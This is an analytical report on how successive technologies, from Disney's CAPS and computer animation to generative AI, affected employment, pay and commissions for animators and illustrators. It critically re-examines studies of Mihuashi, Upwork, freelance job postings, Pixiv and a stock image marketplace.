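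It is unknown how many painters lost their jobs to CAPS. The number was probably modest, because painting for television, a much larger business, had already moved abroad. Painters could have learned to choose and apply colours on a screen, a new task similar to their old one, but there is no record of how many did. Cartoon Brew's *Disney’s Quartet Of Remaining Ink And Paint Artists* introduces the last four people at Disney who still ink and paint by hand.

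Disney's animation staff grew from 125 in 1985 to 1,500 in 1995. The boom started before CAPS, the studio's computer system, was in general use. *The Little Mermaid*, one of the hits that launched the boom, was made almost entirely with painted cels. Home video had also given Disney a second way to earn money from every film. CAPS made elaborate camera moves much easier, which may have helped later films to sell, but Disney had begun hiring for other reasons.

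### From drawings to digital figures

The last of the five changes began with Pixar's *Toy Story* in 1995, the first feature film made entirely with computer animation. Studios that switched no longer needed in-betweeners, or clean-up artists to turn rough drawings into final lines, but they needed modellers, riggers and people to light each scene.

Disney, the largest employer of drawing animators, had 2,200 employees in its animation unit at the unit's peak in 1999, according to The Advocate's *Walt Disney lays off 250 animation employees* (2002). By March 2002 the unit was down to about 1,300, and Disney planned to cut it to 1,000 by May 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney Confirms Animation Cuts*. The only breakdown by craft comes from the union, which in 2001 expected the number of drawing animators to fall from 71 to about 34. The Los Angeles Times (2001) also reported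 planned layoffs for 33 of 127 clean-up animators and 23 of 41 layout artists. According to Sito's *Late Great 2D Animation Renaissance Part 2*, Disney laid off 1,400 people from 2003 and closed its animation studios in Paris, Tokyo and Orlando.

Pay fell as well. During the boom, competition between studios had raised an experienced animator's weekly pay from $1,500 to nearly $3,000. The Los Angeles Times article *Disney Plans Big Cuts in Feature Animation* cited sources who said Disney would demand cuts of 30 to 50 percent as contracts expired. Those cuts would reduce weekly pay of $3,000 to between $1,500 and $2,100, close to the level before the boom. Much of the drop therefore seems to reverse the raises caused by studios competing for animators.

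Labour savings also seem unlikely to explain why studios switched to computers. Sito, an animator and former union leader, writes that by 2000 a feature cost about a million dollars a minute whether it was drawn or computer-animated. Drawn films such as *Treasure Planet* flopped for many reasons, including excessive overheads and audiences tired of cartoon musicals, while computer-animated films had hit after hit, and studios followed the audience. In the task-based model, a machine takes over a task because it is cheaper, but here customers switched to a different kind of film, which reduced the value of the skills used to make the old kind.

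Some displaced artists got the new jobs. Disney's first fully computer-animated feature after the switch was *Chicken Little* (2005). *Making The Leap*, a conference presentation about the studio's retraining, states that half the film's crew came from drawn animation, most of them with very little computer experience. In Animation World Network's *From Pencils to Pixels*, Frank Gladstone of DreamWorks says that background painters and some clean-up artists moved most easily. The painters became good at lighting because they had always painted light, and the clean-up artists became animators once nobody had to judge the quality of their drawing. Effects animators, who used to draw flames and rain, had a harder time because their new job involved programming. Others had to change careers.

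The same article reports that the union trained 800 members in the new software with help from a federal grant. Hundreds of those who took classes still lost their jobs, and the article does not include the number who found work using the software. Disney committed $1 million to retraining, or about $770 for each of its 1,300 employees at the time.

Many of the new jobs went to newcomers. Scott (1998), in *Multimedia and digital visual effects*, surveyed workers in southern California's digital effects industry for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' journal. They were mostly young, highly educated and well paid, and most came from outside the region. Effects companies also worked on live-action films, so they are an imperfect guide to animation studios. Still, the survey suggests that an industry can grow quickly in the city where displaced workers live and hire mostly other people.

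### Photography and stock images

Halftone printing, which reproduces a picture as a pattern of tiny dots, at first helped illustrators but later hurt them. Until the 1880s, a magazine could print a drawing only after an engraver had cut it into a wooden block. Halftone removed that step. Engravers lost their trade, but magazines could afford many more pictures, and American illustrators had several decades of good commissions.

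The same process could also print photographs. Photographs replaced drawings in the news first, then in advertising once good colour film became available in the 1930s. Illustrators kept fiction and cover work longest, where editors wanted scenes that nobody could photograph. Norman Rockwell painted more than 300 covers for *The Saturday Evening Post* between 1916 and 1963, by which time the magazine was turning to photographs.

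Television also reduced demand for illustration by drawing advertisers away from the big illustrated magazines. *Collier's* closed in 1957 and *The Saturday Evening Post* in 1969, so illustrators would have lost those commissions even without photography. Some moved to paperback covers and children's books. The share who did so is unknown because official statistics counted illustrators together with painters and other artists.

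Stock agencies competed mainly on price. After iStockphoto opened in 2000, a small web image could cost about a dollar. Many of the sellers were amateurs who didn't depend on the income. But buyers had to choose from pictures that already existed. A publisher could find a photograph of a lighthouse, but not a picture of the heroine of a particular novel standing in front of it with her dog. Illustrators kept the commissions for such specific pictures.

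### Did technology create the jobs?

The Los Angeles union's numbers are the best evidence for the claim about growth. The later entries come from the union, Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Reports Over 25% of LA Area Employees Are Women* (2018) and Cartoon Brew. The last total is inferred from Cartoon Brew's figures for women. Some entries count members and others count people in union jobs, so small differences between them mean little.

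| Year | People | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 2,079 | First strike over foreign subcontracting |
| 1987 | 800 | Television drawing and painting done abroad |
| Late 1990s | Almost 3,000 | Feature films, cable and home video |
| 2015 | 3,306 | Early years of streaming |
| 2018 | 4,230 | Streaming services ordering more series |
| About 2021 | About 5,460 | Height of the streaming boom |

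Employment passed its old record and then more than doubled it, but the increases coincided much more closely with the arrival of new customers than with the arrival of new tools. Sito describes how *The Simpsons* and the new cable channels created a television boom around 1990, when most of those shows were still drawn by hand. The growth after 2015 came long after studios had switched to computer animation, and much of it was in storyboards and design, which computer animation had not created. Limited animation is the clearest case of a cheaper method leading to more work, but even that growth depended on television.

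The effects of technology and demand cannot be fully separated. Other companies opened animation studios because of Pixar's hits, so those jobs were partly due to computer animation. Xerography may also have kept Disney in the business long enough to have a boom. But the word "always" is still wrong, because Disney's staff stayed small for 25 years after the photocopier arrived and shrank by more than half when computer animation took over. Sarandos's claim about the total is plausible, but the history gives little reason to expect a new tool to create jobs without new buyers.

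Union membership grew overall, but the displaced workers did worse. When painters still worked in Los Angeles, the union had about 1,500 members, and roughly half of them, about 750, were women. By 2015 total membership had more than doubled, but the number of women had fallen slightly, to 692, because subcontracting and computers together had removed the departments that hired them. Women made up 42 percent of background artists that year but only 5 percent of animators. By about 2021 the union had 1,725 women, though few of them can ever have painted cels for a living, since the union attributed the rise to women coming out of art colleges.

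This history only weakly supports the prediction that new tasks absorb displaced workers. New tasks appeared after most of the changes, as the reinstatement effect requires, but the workers who got them tended to have a skill that carried over, such as an eye for light. Inkers had spent years learning to draw a perfectly tapered line, which no later process needed. Disney had also kept them apart from the animators, and Craig recalled that most painters didn't know how a cartoon was made, which probably made it harder for them to move into other departments.

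### How generative AI compares

As with earlier technologies, studios hope generative AI will save money on the repetitive steps between the key drawings and the finished frame, and executives expect to spend the savings on more production. The Decoder's *Netflix's 300 AI productions show how fast the technology is spreading* reports that one Netflix series made 17 minutes of AI-assisted footage at half the usual cost, and that Netflix co-CEO Ted Sarandos thinks the savings will "likely" go into more content, with no cut to the company's $20 billion budget.

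Even with a constant budget, artists' total pay would fall unless new human tasks appeared, because part of the budget now goes to computing. New tasks did appear after 1995, because digital characters took a lot of work to build and light. In the mid-2000s, Gladstone thought 50 or 60 people could make an animated feature, but the big studios kept employing hundreds on each film and used the extra capacity to make more elaborate pictures. Studios could do the same with AI, though adding detail with a video model takes much less human work than it did with 1990s software.

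Image generators differ from these earlier technologies most in how much of the job they can do. The photocopier copied an animator's drawing and CAPS coloured a pencil drawing, so people still did the steps that came before. An image generator can produce a finished picture from a sentence. It can also produce the specific scenes that photographers and stock agencies could not supply, so illustrators may lose the commissions they had kept despite that earlier competition.

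Customers can use generative AI themselves, whereas the savings from Disney's Xerox process in 1961 could reach the public only through a studio that still employed animators and painters.

Artists have also had less time to adjust to generative AI than they had with computer animation. Ten years passed between *Toy Story* and *Chicken Little*, long enough for a union to find a grant and run classes. The first good image generators reached the public within months of each other. Each recovery in Los Angeles also depended on a new outlet for animation: first television, then cable and home video, then streaming. The closest equivalent now is the short serial made for phones, but companies in China, where the format is growing fastest, already make many of these serials mostly with AI.

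## Commissions and freelance jobs: prices, orders and earnings

Fans who wanted pictures of anime characters were among the first illustration buyers to get a cheap AI alternative. In the months that followed, artists on Mihuashi, a Chinese marketplace where many of these fans place commissions, received more orders and earned more money. But designers and illustrators on Upwork, an American site where clients hire freelancers for short projects, lost jobs and income. Both findings come from difference-in-differences studies, and the published percentages in both are easy to misread.

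### Mihuashi and the NovelAI leak

On 6 October 2022, three days after NovelAI launched its image generator, hackers stole the model and put it online. Anyone with a suitable computer could then make anime pictures for free. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, use the leak as a natural experiment. They argue that Chinese artists had faced almost no competition from AI before it, because language, payment and policy restrictions kept people in China away from foreign generators. (Stable Diffusion had been free to download since August, so a few people probably had a head start.)

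A customer on Mihuashi posts an order with a category, a description and a budget range, such as 50 to 200 yuan. Interested artists apply, the customer picks one and pays when the picture is finished, and the site keeps 5 percent. Zhang and colleagues collected 197,068 orders placed between January 2022 and February 2023. They dropped 408 with budgets above 70,000 yuan (about $10,000) because they thought these were too expensive to be real.

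They then compared two of the site's 13 categories. One was *tachie*, full-body drawings of a standing anime character, which NovelAI's model makes well. The other was wallpapers, such as backgrounds for live streams, which they thought the model would make badly. After the leak, the average price of a character drawing fell by 646 yuan (about $92) relative to wallpapers. Orders rose by 140 a week and revenue by 56,674 yuan (about $8,100) a week.

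The paper reports that prices fell by 64 percent, orders rose by 121 percent and revenue rose by 56 percent. These figures contradict each other, because the changes in prices and orders would leave revenue at 0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80 times its earlier level, a fall of 20 percent.

The mistake is in the conversion from logarithms. Economists often analyse the logarithm of a price or quantity, and for small changes the resulting coefficient is close to a percentage. A coefficient of 0.05 means a rise of 5.1 percent. For large changes the two drift far apart, and the correct formula is

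percentage change = (e^coefficient − 1) × 100

where e is about 2.718. The paper's coefficients are −0.643 for price, 1.21 for orders and 0.567 for revenue, so

- price: e^(−0.643) = 0.53, a fall of 47 percent
- orders: e^(1.21) = 3.35, a rise of 235 percent
- revenue: e^(0.567) = 1.76, a rise of 76 percent

These agree with each other, since 0.53 × 3.35 is about 1.76. The correction makes the result considerably better for artists than the published version, with a smaller fall in price and nearly twice the growth in orders. The same conversion applied to the paper's other estimates gives this picture:

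| Character drawings, compared with wallpapers | Average price | Orders | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | −47% | +235% | +76% |
| Completed orders only | −39% | +223% | +97% |
| Completed by artists registered before the leak | −40% | +222% | +93% |
| Orders for personal use | −63% | +1,816% | +613% |
| Orders for commercial use | −9% | +48% | +34% |

### How much the Mihuashi result can bear

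Only about 15,600 of the 197,068 orders were in the two categories, and roughly a third of those were completed. The paper's standard errors, which should indicate how uncertain each estimate is, are around 0.000000000000002, too small for any real market data. The formula compares results across categories, and with just two categories observed over the same weeks it always gives exactly zero, so the tiny number is a computer's rounding error. The estimates could still be right, but the paper's statements about statistical significance are uninformative.

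The comparison has only one category on each side, so anything else that affected either category after October 2022 would look like an effect of AI. For example, a popular new game or a promotion by Mihuashi could have increased demand for character drawings. The two categories moved together before the leak, which makes such explanations less likely. If AI also led some customers to generate their own wallpapers instead of ordering them, the comparison would overstate the growth in orders for character drawings.

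Zhang and colleagues measured prices by the lower end of each posted budget, not by what customers paid. They reasoned that the lower end better reflects what a customer is willing to pay. The lower ends averaged 844 yuan and the upper ends 2,238, so a customer who had heard about AI might post a lower minimum and still pay the old price.

A bigger problem is that the average price depends on the mix of orders. If a site gets 50 commercial orders a week at 1,500 yuan each and 10 personal ones at 500 yuan, the average is 1,333 yuan. If it then gets 140 more personal orders a week at 500 yuan, the average drops to 750 yuan, even though no artist has cut prices. The average price has fallen by 44 percent, while orders have risen by 233 percent and revenue by 88 percent, which is close to what happened on Mihuashi.

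Most of Mihuashi's growth came from cheap personal orders, which multiplied by 19 from what must have been a handful a week. Commercial orders grew by about half at nearly unchanged prices. Prices for personal orders also fell by 63 percent, so the shift toward personal work can't explain the whole fall in prices, though the new customers may have wanted simpler drawings. A 19-fold rise within five months is so large that it seems worth checking whether the site changed how it sorted or advertised personal orders.

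Zhang and colleagues suggest that NovelAI met demand for cheap pictures that artists had charged too much to meet. They think customers still needed artists for revisions, which the tools of the time handled badly, and that commercial clients needed more detail and worried about copyright. This is plausible, but the data don't record whether the artist used AI on a given order. Some customers may have generated a picture themselves and paid an artist a small amount to fix it.

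### Who earned the extra money

Artists who had registered before the leak completed 97 percent of the orders after it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that newcomers with AI tools did not take over the market, and that incumbents should "embrace generative AI rather than resist it".

The first conclusion holds for those five months, which gave newcomers little time to build a reputation. The evidence doesn't fully support the advice. Anyone who had an account before October 2022 counted as an incumbent, even if they first sold a picture later with NovelAI's help. The group's total revenue nearly doubled, but an artist with steady work before the leak could have lost half of it without changing that total much.

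The study also didn't record hours, so it can't show whether artists' hourly pay rose. Artists completed 3.2 times as many orders at 0.61 times the old price. An artist who used to spend ten hours on a 1,000-yuan drawing would now get about 610 yuan for it, and would have to finish it in 6.1 hours to keep the same hourly pay. If it took longer than that, the artist would be working much more in total for a lower hourly rate. If AI cut the time to 3.1 hours, hourly pay would roughly double and total hours would stay about the same. If AI cut it further, total hours would fall even with the extra orders.

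The prediction that cheaper pictures create more human work has therefore been only partly tested. Demand on Mihuashi grew enough to raise spending, but nobody measured how much time AI saved there, so it is unclear whether the amount of human work also grew.

### What an elasticity of 1.9 means

Dividing the coefficient for orders by the one for price gives 1.21 / 0.643, or about 1.9. If this ratio is treated as a price elasticity of demand, it is close to Bessen's estimate for cotton cloth in 1810, which would put demand for anime portraits in 2022 at a similarly early stage.

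An elasticity should measure how the same customers, with the same tastes, respond to a lower price. The Mihuashi figure mixes that response with the effects of other changes. Publicity about AI art may have made more people want a picture of their favourite character, and the shift towards personal orders lowers the average price even if no artist charges less. The same division gives an elasticity of about 2.1 in the invented example above, where no artist cut prices.

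There is also an error in the other direction. Customers who began generating their own pictures stopped placing orders, so the study counts only orders from the customers who remained. The figure may therefore understate how strongly those customers responded to lower prices.

In the study, a free generator and a growing market for paid anime commissions existed side by side for five months. This rules out the simplest forecast, that customers would stop paying as soon as a free tool could draw the same kind of picture. It is weak evidence about later years, because the study ends in February 2023, before the tools could reliably repeat a character or change one detail of a finished image. It is even weaker evidence about customers who need a fixed number of pictures, such as book publishers.

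### Fewer jobs on Upwork

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the work histories of about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, a marketplace for many kinds of remote freelance work, from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who offered design, image editing or art with people in occupations that image generators could not affect directly, before and after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022. They report that image workers' monthly jobs fell by 2.1 percent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. ChatGPT had almost the same effect on writers a few months later.

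The losses are probably much bigger than those percentages. A typical freelancer in the sample starts one job every two or three months, so most monthly entries are zero. Zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues used a similar function that accepts zeros, the inverse hyperbolic sine. Its coefficients are close to percentage changes for someone with many jobs a month, but closer to changes in the number of jobs for someone who has none in most months. For a freelancer who averages 0.4 jobs a month, a coefficient of −0.02 then means about 0.02 fewer jobs a month, a loss of about 5%.

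In the paper's breakdown for writers, the chance of getting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level, and writers who did find work got 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together these imply a fall in writers' jobs of about 14 percent (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86), not 2 percent. If image workers' losses split the same way, they also lost about one job in seven.

Even this could be an underestimate, because the researchers downloaded the profiles in April 2023 and so missed anyone who had already closed an account. They also count the spring of 2022 as part of the AI period, although OpenAI was then admitting users to DALL-E 2 only by invitation. However, they had only about four months of data from before the announcement, which is a short time for checking that the two groups were following similar trends. To partly address this, they compared image workers'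 results with the same people's results a year earlier, and still found a loss.

The records also can't show whether clients stopped hiring or freelancers stopped looking for work on the site. Some of the missing jobs may have moved elsewhere, though Hui and colleagues cite earlier research finding that few freelancers use several platforms at once. In a later summary for Brookings, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui and Reshef write that the declines were still growing at the end of their data.

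### Did the best freelancers lose most?

Skill did not appear to protect image workers. In an earlier version of their paper, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) split freelancers by past earnings and found that image workers in the top half lost a further 7 percent of their jobs and 14 percent of their income. The extra losses were smaller among writers.

The researchers offer several explanations. Weaker freelancers may have gained more from using AI, which narrowed the gap in quality. Top freelancers also charged more per job and did not cut their prices significantly, so they had become expensive compared with the alternatives. Top freelancers may also do kinds of work that AI replaces more easily.

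Part of the pattern may come from the same problem with zeros. If a freelancer who gets one job a year and one who gets three jobs a month both lose a tenth of their work, the busier one shows a much larger drop on this scale, because the other has no jobs in most months anyway. So there is good evidence that top freelancers lost work, but weaker evidence that they lost a larger share of it than other freelancers did.

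One widely quoted version of this result can't be right. In *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Hui says that every 1 percent of extra past earnings brought a further 1.7 percent fall in writers' monthly income. Taken literally, that would mean a writer who had earned twice as much as a colleague lost an extra 170 percent of income. The 1.7 percent probably applies to past earnings about 2.7 times as high, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale.

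### Counting the jobs that clients post

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) counted the jobs clients advertised, which measures demand more directly than freelancers' work histories, since those show only the jobs someone got. Their data cover almost 1.4 million posts on a large, unnamed freelancing site from July 2021 to July 2023. They used an algorithm to group the posts by the skills clients asked for, then compared graphic design and 3D modelling with data entry, audio and video work. After the image generators arrived, design posts fell by 18.5 percent and 3D posts by 15.6 percent relative to the comparison group, or about 17 percent overall.

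The paper's table of averages makes it possible to see where these figures come from. For each category it gives the average logarithm of weekly posts per country, before and after:

| Category | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | 3.05 | 2.69 | −0.36 |
| 3D modelling | 1.81 | 1.49 | −0.32 |
| Data entry | 2.13 | 1.88 | −0.25 |
| Video services | 1.31 | 1.17 | −0.14 |
| Audio services | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.07 |

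Every category shrank. The three comparison categories fell by 0.15 on average, and design fell by 0.21 more, which converts to a relative loss of about 19 percent. This estimate depends heavily on the comparison category. Design lost about 10 percent relative to data entry alone and 25 percent relative to audio alone.

The same table also lists each category's share of all posts, and these shares give a different result. Before the generators, the two image categories, design and 3D modelling, together made up 27.6 percent of posts and the three comparison categories 12.2 percent. Afterwards the figures were 30.2 and 13.5 percent. The number of image posts per comparison post fell by only about 1 percent, from 2.27 to 2.24.

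The gap between 1 percent and 17 percent seems to arise because the study gives every country the same weight, so a change in a country with five posts a week counts as much as one in the United States. Taking logarithms of small counts adds a distortion. The study includes weeks with no posts, so it presumably adds one to each count before taking the logarithm. If every category lost 30 percent of its posts, a category with 20 posts a week would fall from ln 21 to ln 15, a drop of 0.34, while a category with one post would fall from ln 2 to ln 1.7, a drop of only 0.16. The larger category would appear to have lost an extra 16 percent, although both lost the same share. Graphic design is by far the largest of these categories and audio the smallest. The distortion in the real estimate would be milder than in this example, since data entry and video are bigger than audio, but it would still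 tend to exaggerate the loss.

Demirci and colleagues got similar results from several versions of difference-in-differences, but changing the method doesn't help if the weights and logarithms stay the same. The 17 percent is best read as an upper estimate for that site, and the number of image jobs posted there may have fallen hardly any faster than the number of other jobs.

### A study that found no clear effect

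Liu, Xu and colleagues got close to zero with similar data. In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), they analysed 1.6 million jobs from September 2021 to August 2023. Their site has 2,719 different skill labels and the one in *Who Is AI Replacing?* has 2,712, so the two papers may well describe the same platform. Liu and colleagues divided the jobs into many small markets and found that ChatGPT reduced postings by about 20 percent in those most exposed to it, mainly text and programming. (They report 22 percent, which is another unconverted logarithm.)

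Two tests measured changes in job postings in image markets. The first covers July to November 2022, after the public got access to image generators but before ChatGPT. The estimated change in postings was −0.2 percent, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The second was designed to check whether excitement over ChatGPT led more clients to try image generators too. It estimated a 5 percent fall in postings, with a plausible range from an 11 percent fall to a 1 percent rise.

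Liu and colleagues suggest that image generators were not yet powerful or general enough to affect many jobs, but their results don't show that there was no effect. The first test stops eight weeks after NovelAI's launch. The second treats July to November 2022 as pre-AI, so it would miss any loss that had already happened. The monetary estimates are also very imprecise. Both tests are consistent with a 20 percent drop in the value of completed image jobs, but the range for job postings excludes a 17 percent fall.

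### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Data end | What it counts | Result for image work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2023 | Orders for anime characters | Orders +235%, revenue +76% (converted) |
| Hui and colleagues | April 2023 | Jobs and earnings per freelancer | Reported as −2.1% and −5.2%; true loss of jobs probably larger |
| Demirci and colleagues | July 2023 | Jobs that clients post | −17%, or about −1% by share of posts |
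| Liu and colleagues | August 2023 | Jobs that clients post | No clear change |

The three studies of general freelancing sites differ less than their headlines suggest. Most of the evidence from the unnamed site or sites is consistent with a fall in image postings of between zero and a tenth. Upwork's freelancers may have lost more than that, but jobs per person can also fall because more people are competing for the same work. The published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* reports that competition among freelancers increased as postings fell.

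Mihuashi is the real exception, most likely because of its customers. A company won't order a second logo just because logos have become cheaper, but many fans probably wanted portraits they could not afford, and Bessen's theory predicts growth where there is such unmet demand. This explanation would be more convincing if more than one market had grown, especially since the study of Mihuashi is the weakest of the four.

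All four sets of data end by August 2023, about a year and a half before OpenAI built an image generator into ChatGPT's main model. They measure how clients and artists reacted to tools that often drew hands badly and could not reliably spell a company's name. A client who tried one of these tools for a logo in 2022 and went back to a designer might stay with the tool in 2026.

### Lower offers without lost orders

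A client can also push down the price of a job by saying AI could do it, then hire a person without having used AI for the job. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. Eleven worked in design and media, and ten of those used generative AI themselves. Israt Jahan, who does marketing work that includes design, said that when she asks clients why their offer is low, "they say, 'I can do this with AI, too.'"

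A simple bargaining model shows why such a remark can work. Suppose a logo is worth V to the client, the designer won't work for less than r, and the client could get something worth U from an image generator at almost no cost. If the two sides split the gain from the deal equally, the price is

P = (V + r − U) / 2

With V = $100, r = $20 and no generator, the designer gets $60. If the client could generate a logo worth U = $50 to them, the price drops to $35, even though the designer still does all the work. Each further dollar of U lowers the price by another 50 cents, until U reaches $80 and the price reaches the designer's minimum of $20. Above that, the client stops hiring.

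In this model, prices fall before orders disappear, so a count of orders would miss the early damage. The designer also cannot check U, the value of the generated logo to the client. If U is $10, the price should be $55, but a designer who believes it is $50 will accept $35. A client can therefore gain $20 by sounding confident. Freelancers with many competitors are in a poor position to test the claim by holding out for a higher price.

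Sajjad Hossain told Hasan that designers in his community used to have an unwritten rule against charging less than five dollars for a logo, but that people now charge one, two or three. He had left graphic design for academic writing because the simple work no longer paid. But he blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva, which let anyone assemble a logo from ready-made parts. Afsana Islam, who does graphic and web design, said that clients can now usually get small things such as images and content ideas for free.

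Hasan describes an "adoption bind" in which freelancers use AI to keep up, but clients and competitors have the same tools, so the time saved leads to lower prices. Thirteen of the 30 freelancers both used AI and said it was replacing freelance work. Most people who expected replacement thought it would happen to someone else, such as beginners or workers in other fields. Nobody said their own use of AI had lowered their prices, so the bind is Hasan's interpretation of their accounts.

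The evidence that clients bargain by threat is limited. Only three of the 30 participants directly described pressure on prices, and one of them worked mainly in design. Most participants were students whom Hasan found through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups, and they were reporting what clients had said to them. The interviews show that the tactic exists, but not how common it is.

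The Upwork records show little sign of falling rates up to April 2023. Among writers who found work, the number of jobs fell by 4.7 percent and income by 5.1 percent, so pay per job barely changed, though the income figure is imprecise. Top freelancers, including those in image work, also kept their prices roughly the same. Timing could explain the difference, since clients in 2025 had much better tools to point to. Or falling rates may mainly affect people at the cheap end of the market, who sold the simple logos and banners that generators make best.

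Lamia Siddiqua, a graphic designer, told Hasan that many clients now generate an idea with AI and send it as the brief, which she then redoes "in our own way". Redoing this work is a new task that could raise designers' pay if clients can't manage without it. Hasan suggests tracking what clients offer for the same type of task over several years, which would show whether they pay more for the remaining work or pay less because they have already done part of the job.

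## Artists who do not use AI in markets filled with AI images

AI can cost artists money even if none of their clients uses it. People find artists on sites such as Pixiv by browsing, and they have limited time to browse. Suppose 100 new drawings a day share 10,000 views, an average of 100 each. If 28 AI pictures join them and visitors browse no longer than before, the average falls to about 78. The artists lose 22 percent of their views even if no viewer prefers the AI pictures. They lose more if some viewers prefer the AI pictures or buy them instead.

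### Fewer bookmarks and fewer uploads on Pixiv

Visitors to Pixiv don't seem to have browsed much more when AI images arrived. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, Wei and Tyson (2024) collected 15.2 million works posted there from January 2022 to early January 2024. Weekly uploads rose from roughly 130,000 to a peak of 200,000, but views and comments did not rise to match.

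According to Kim and colleagues, illustrators who joined Pixiv after NovelAI's launch made about 90 percent of its AI content. The newcomers who used AI posted about 15 works a month, while established illustrators averaged 1.6. Fewer than one in 200 established illustrators switched to using mainly AI.

Kim and colleagues tracked 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists who had posted before the launch, using data up to March 2023. Illustrators cut their uploads by 10.1 percent relative to comic artists, or about one picture every six months for the average illustrator. New bookmarks, which users make to save a picture to their own collection, fell much more, by 28.5 to 32.4 percent per illustration relative to comics. That is more than the 22 percent in the example, but AI's share of the site kept growing. Wei and Tyson found that by April 2023 AI works received 32 percent of the bookmarks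 on new uploads.

The 10.1 percent figure doesn't capture the effect of artists quitting, because Kim and colleagues count each artist only up to the month of their last post. Someone who stopped in November 2022 disappears from the data instead of adding months with zero posts. Wei and Tyson found that the number of active older accounts stayed stable, so there was probably no mass departure in those months. But fewer new creators of human-made work joined, about 66,500 in the first months of 2023 compared with about 69,300 in the same months of 2022.

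The most prolific 1 percent of illustrators, who had posted more than 12 works a month, cut their uploads by about 15 percent, while the less productive half posted 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches or details, but they have no data on this.

Artists lost more where AI competed with them directly. Kim and colleagues measured this competition in 56 popular series and in original work by dividing the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. The game Genshin Impact had the highest ratio. Their estimates imply that bookmarks per illustration fell about 45 percent further in a series with one AI illustration for every two earlier illustrations than in a series with none, and that uploads fell about 7 percent further. The link with bookmarks is strong, but chance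 could produce a link with uploads this large about one time in 13.

Some illustrators moved into other subjects. The 15 percent whose favourite series had attracted the most AI pictures began drawing a slightly wider range, averaging 0.06 more series a month than other illustrators, the equivalent of one artist in 17 adding a series. Among illustrators who had relied on the tags that AI users favoured, such as hair colour or clothing, use of those tags fell about 2 percentage points from 20 percent. Part of this may be unrelated to AI, because people chosen for an unusual habit tend to drift back towards the average, and the other illustrators did start using those tags more.

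### Are comics still a valid comparison?

All these estimates except the last two depend on comic artists being unaffected by AI, which was only roughly true even in the winter of 2022–23. About a fifth of the comic artists also posted many illustrations, so AI probably hurt some of them too, and the true loss to illustrators may be larger.

The result for artists who sell their work depends even more on the comparison group. Illustrators who linked to a commercial site in most of their posts cut uploads by 14.3 percent relative to commercial comic artists, while other illustrators cut theirs by 9.4 percent relative to other comic artists. The paper's coefficients show that this gap comes from the comic artists rather than from a larger fall in commercial illustrators' uploads. After the launch, commercial comic artists increased their uploads by about 12 percent relative to other comic artists,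 and commercial illustrators' uploads held up about 6 percent better than those of other illustrators. Comic artists who sell printed books may have posted more because fan conventions were recovering from the pandemic, in which case the 14.3 percent figure overstates the effect of AI.

With today's more consistent tools, the same comparison could miss most of the damage. If AI now cut illustrators' uploads by 20 percent and comic artists' by 15 percent, the method would show a loss of only 6 percent (1 − 0.80/0.85). It would show no loss if AI hurt both groups equally. A new study would need a comparison group in which a rule prohibits AI, since technical limits keep disappearing.

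### AI images on a stock marketplace

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) examines artists who do not use AI on a marketplace with almost half a billion stock images and videos. In December 2022 the platform started accepting AI images if sellers labelled them. For legal reasons, it kept them out of some markets, such as those for pictures containing brand names. The paper compares the markets that allowed AI images with those that did not. The platform charges the same for every image, so sellers could not respond by cutting prices.

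The figures changed considerably between the 2025 version and the one in Goldberg (2026), *Generative AI & Creative Goods*:

| Change in markets open to AI | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +78% | +136% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | "fall substantially" | −28% |

Both versions show the market growing while artists who don't use AI lose ground, so the direction of these effects seems solid, though their estimated sizes may change again. Goldberg and Lam did change their conclusion about the variety of images. In 2025 they reported that AI had increased it, but the 2026 version describes AI images as heavily concentrated in a few kinds, which may limit their value to buyers.

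For every 100 sales in the open markets before the change, the 2026 figures imply 182 afterwards, 72 of non-AI images and 110 of AI images. Even if AI images took all 28 sales that non-AI images lost, the other 82 AI sales were new. Demand therefore grew a great deal, but artists who worked without AI got none of the growth. Some of the new sales may have brought in little money, because buyers pay for a monthly allowance of images and may have just used more of it.

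The artists who stayed seem to have worked harder for the same sales. The number of non-AI artists fell by 29 percent, new non-AI images by 15 percent, and sales of non-AI images by 28 percent. A rough calculation from these separate estimates suggests that each remaining artist made about 20 percent more images (0.85/0.71) and sold about as many as before (0.72/0.71). Some of the 29 percent stayed but started using AI, as Waikar (2025) notes in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*. Others may have moved to the closed markets, which would make the estimated loss too large.

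Goldberg and Lam think the weaker artists left, since the average quality of non-AI images rose by 2 percent. The remaining artists moved into niches, but these may not protect them for long. In the 2025 version of their paper, small specialised markets went almost entirely to AI. Non-AI pictures of people held up better, possibly because sellers need a signed release from the person shown, which is hard to get for an AI-generated person.

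### Did artists stop working or stop posting?

On 11 November 2022 DeviantArt, one of the largest art sites, launched an image generator called DreamUp. The site enrolled every artist's uploads as training data by default, but reversed this two days later after protests, according to *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024). Later slides on the same study (Lin, 2025) compare 4,388 digital artists who didn't use AI with 559 makers of crafts such as jewellery and dolls. The digital artists' posts fell by 21 percent, or by 10 to 19 percent when a few extremely prolific artists are handled differently. Artists can leave one site and keep working, so a fall in posts does not necessarily mean a fall in work.

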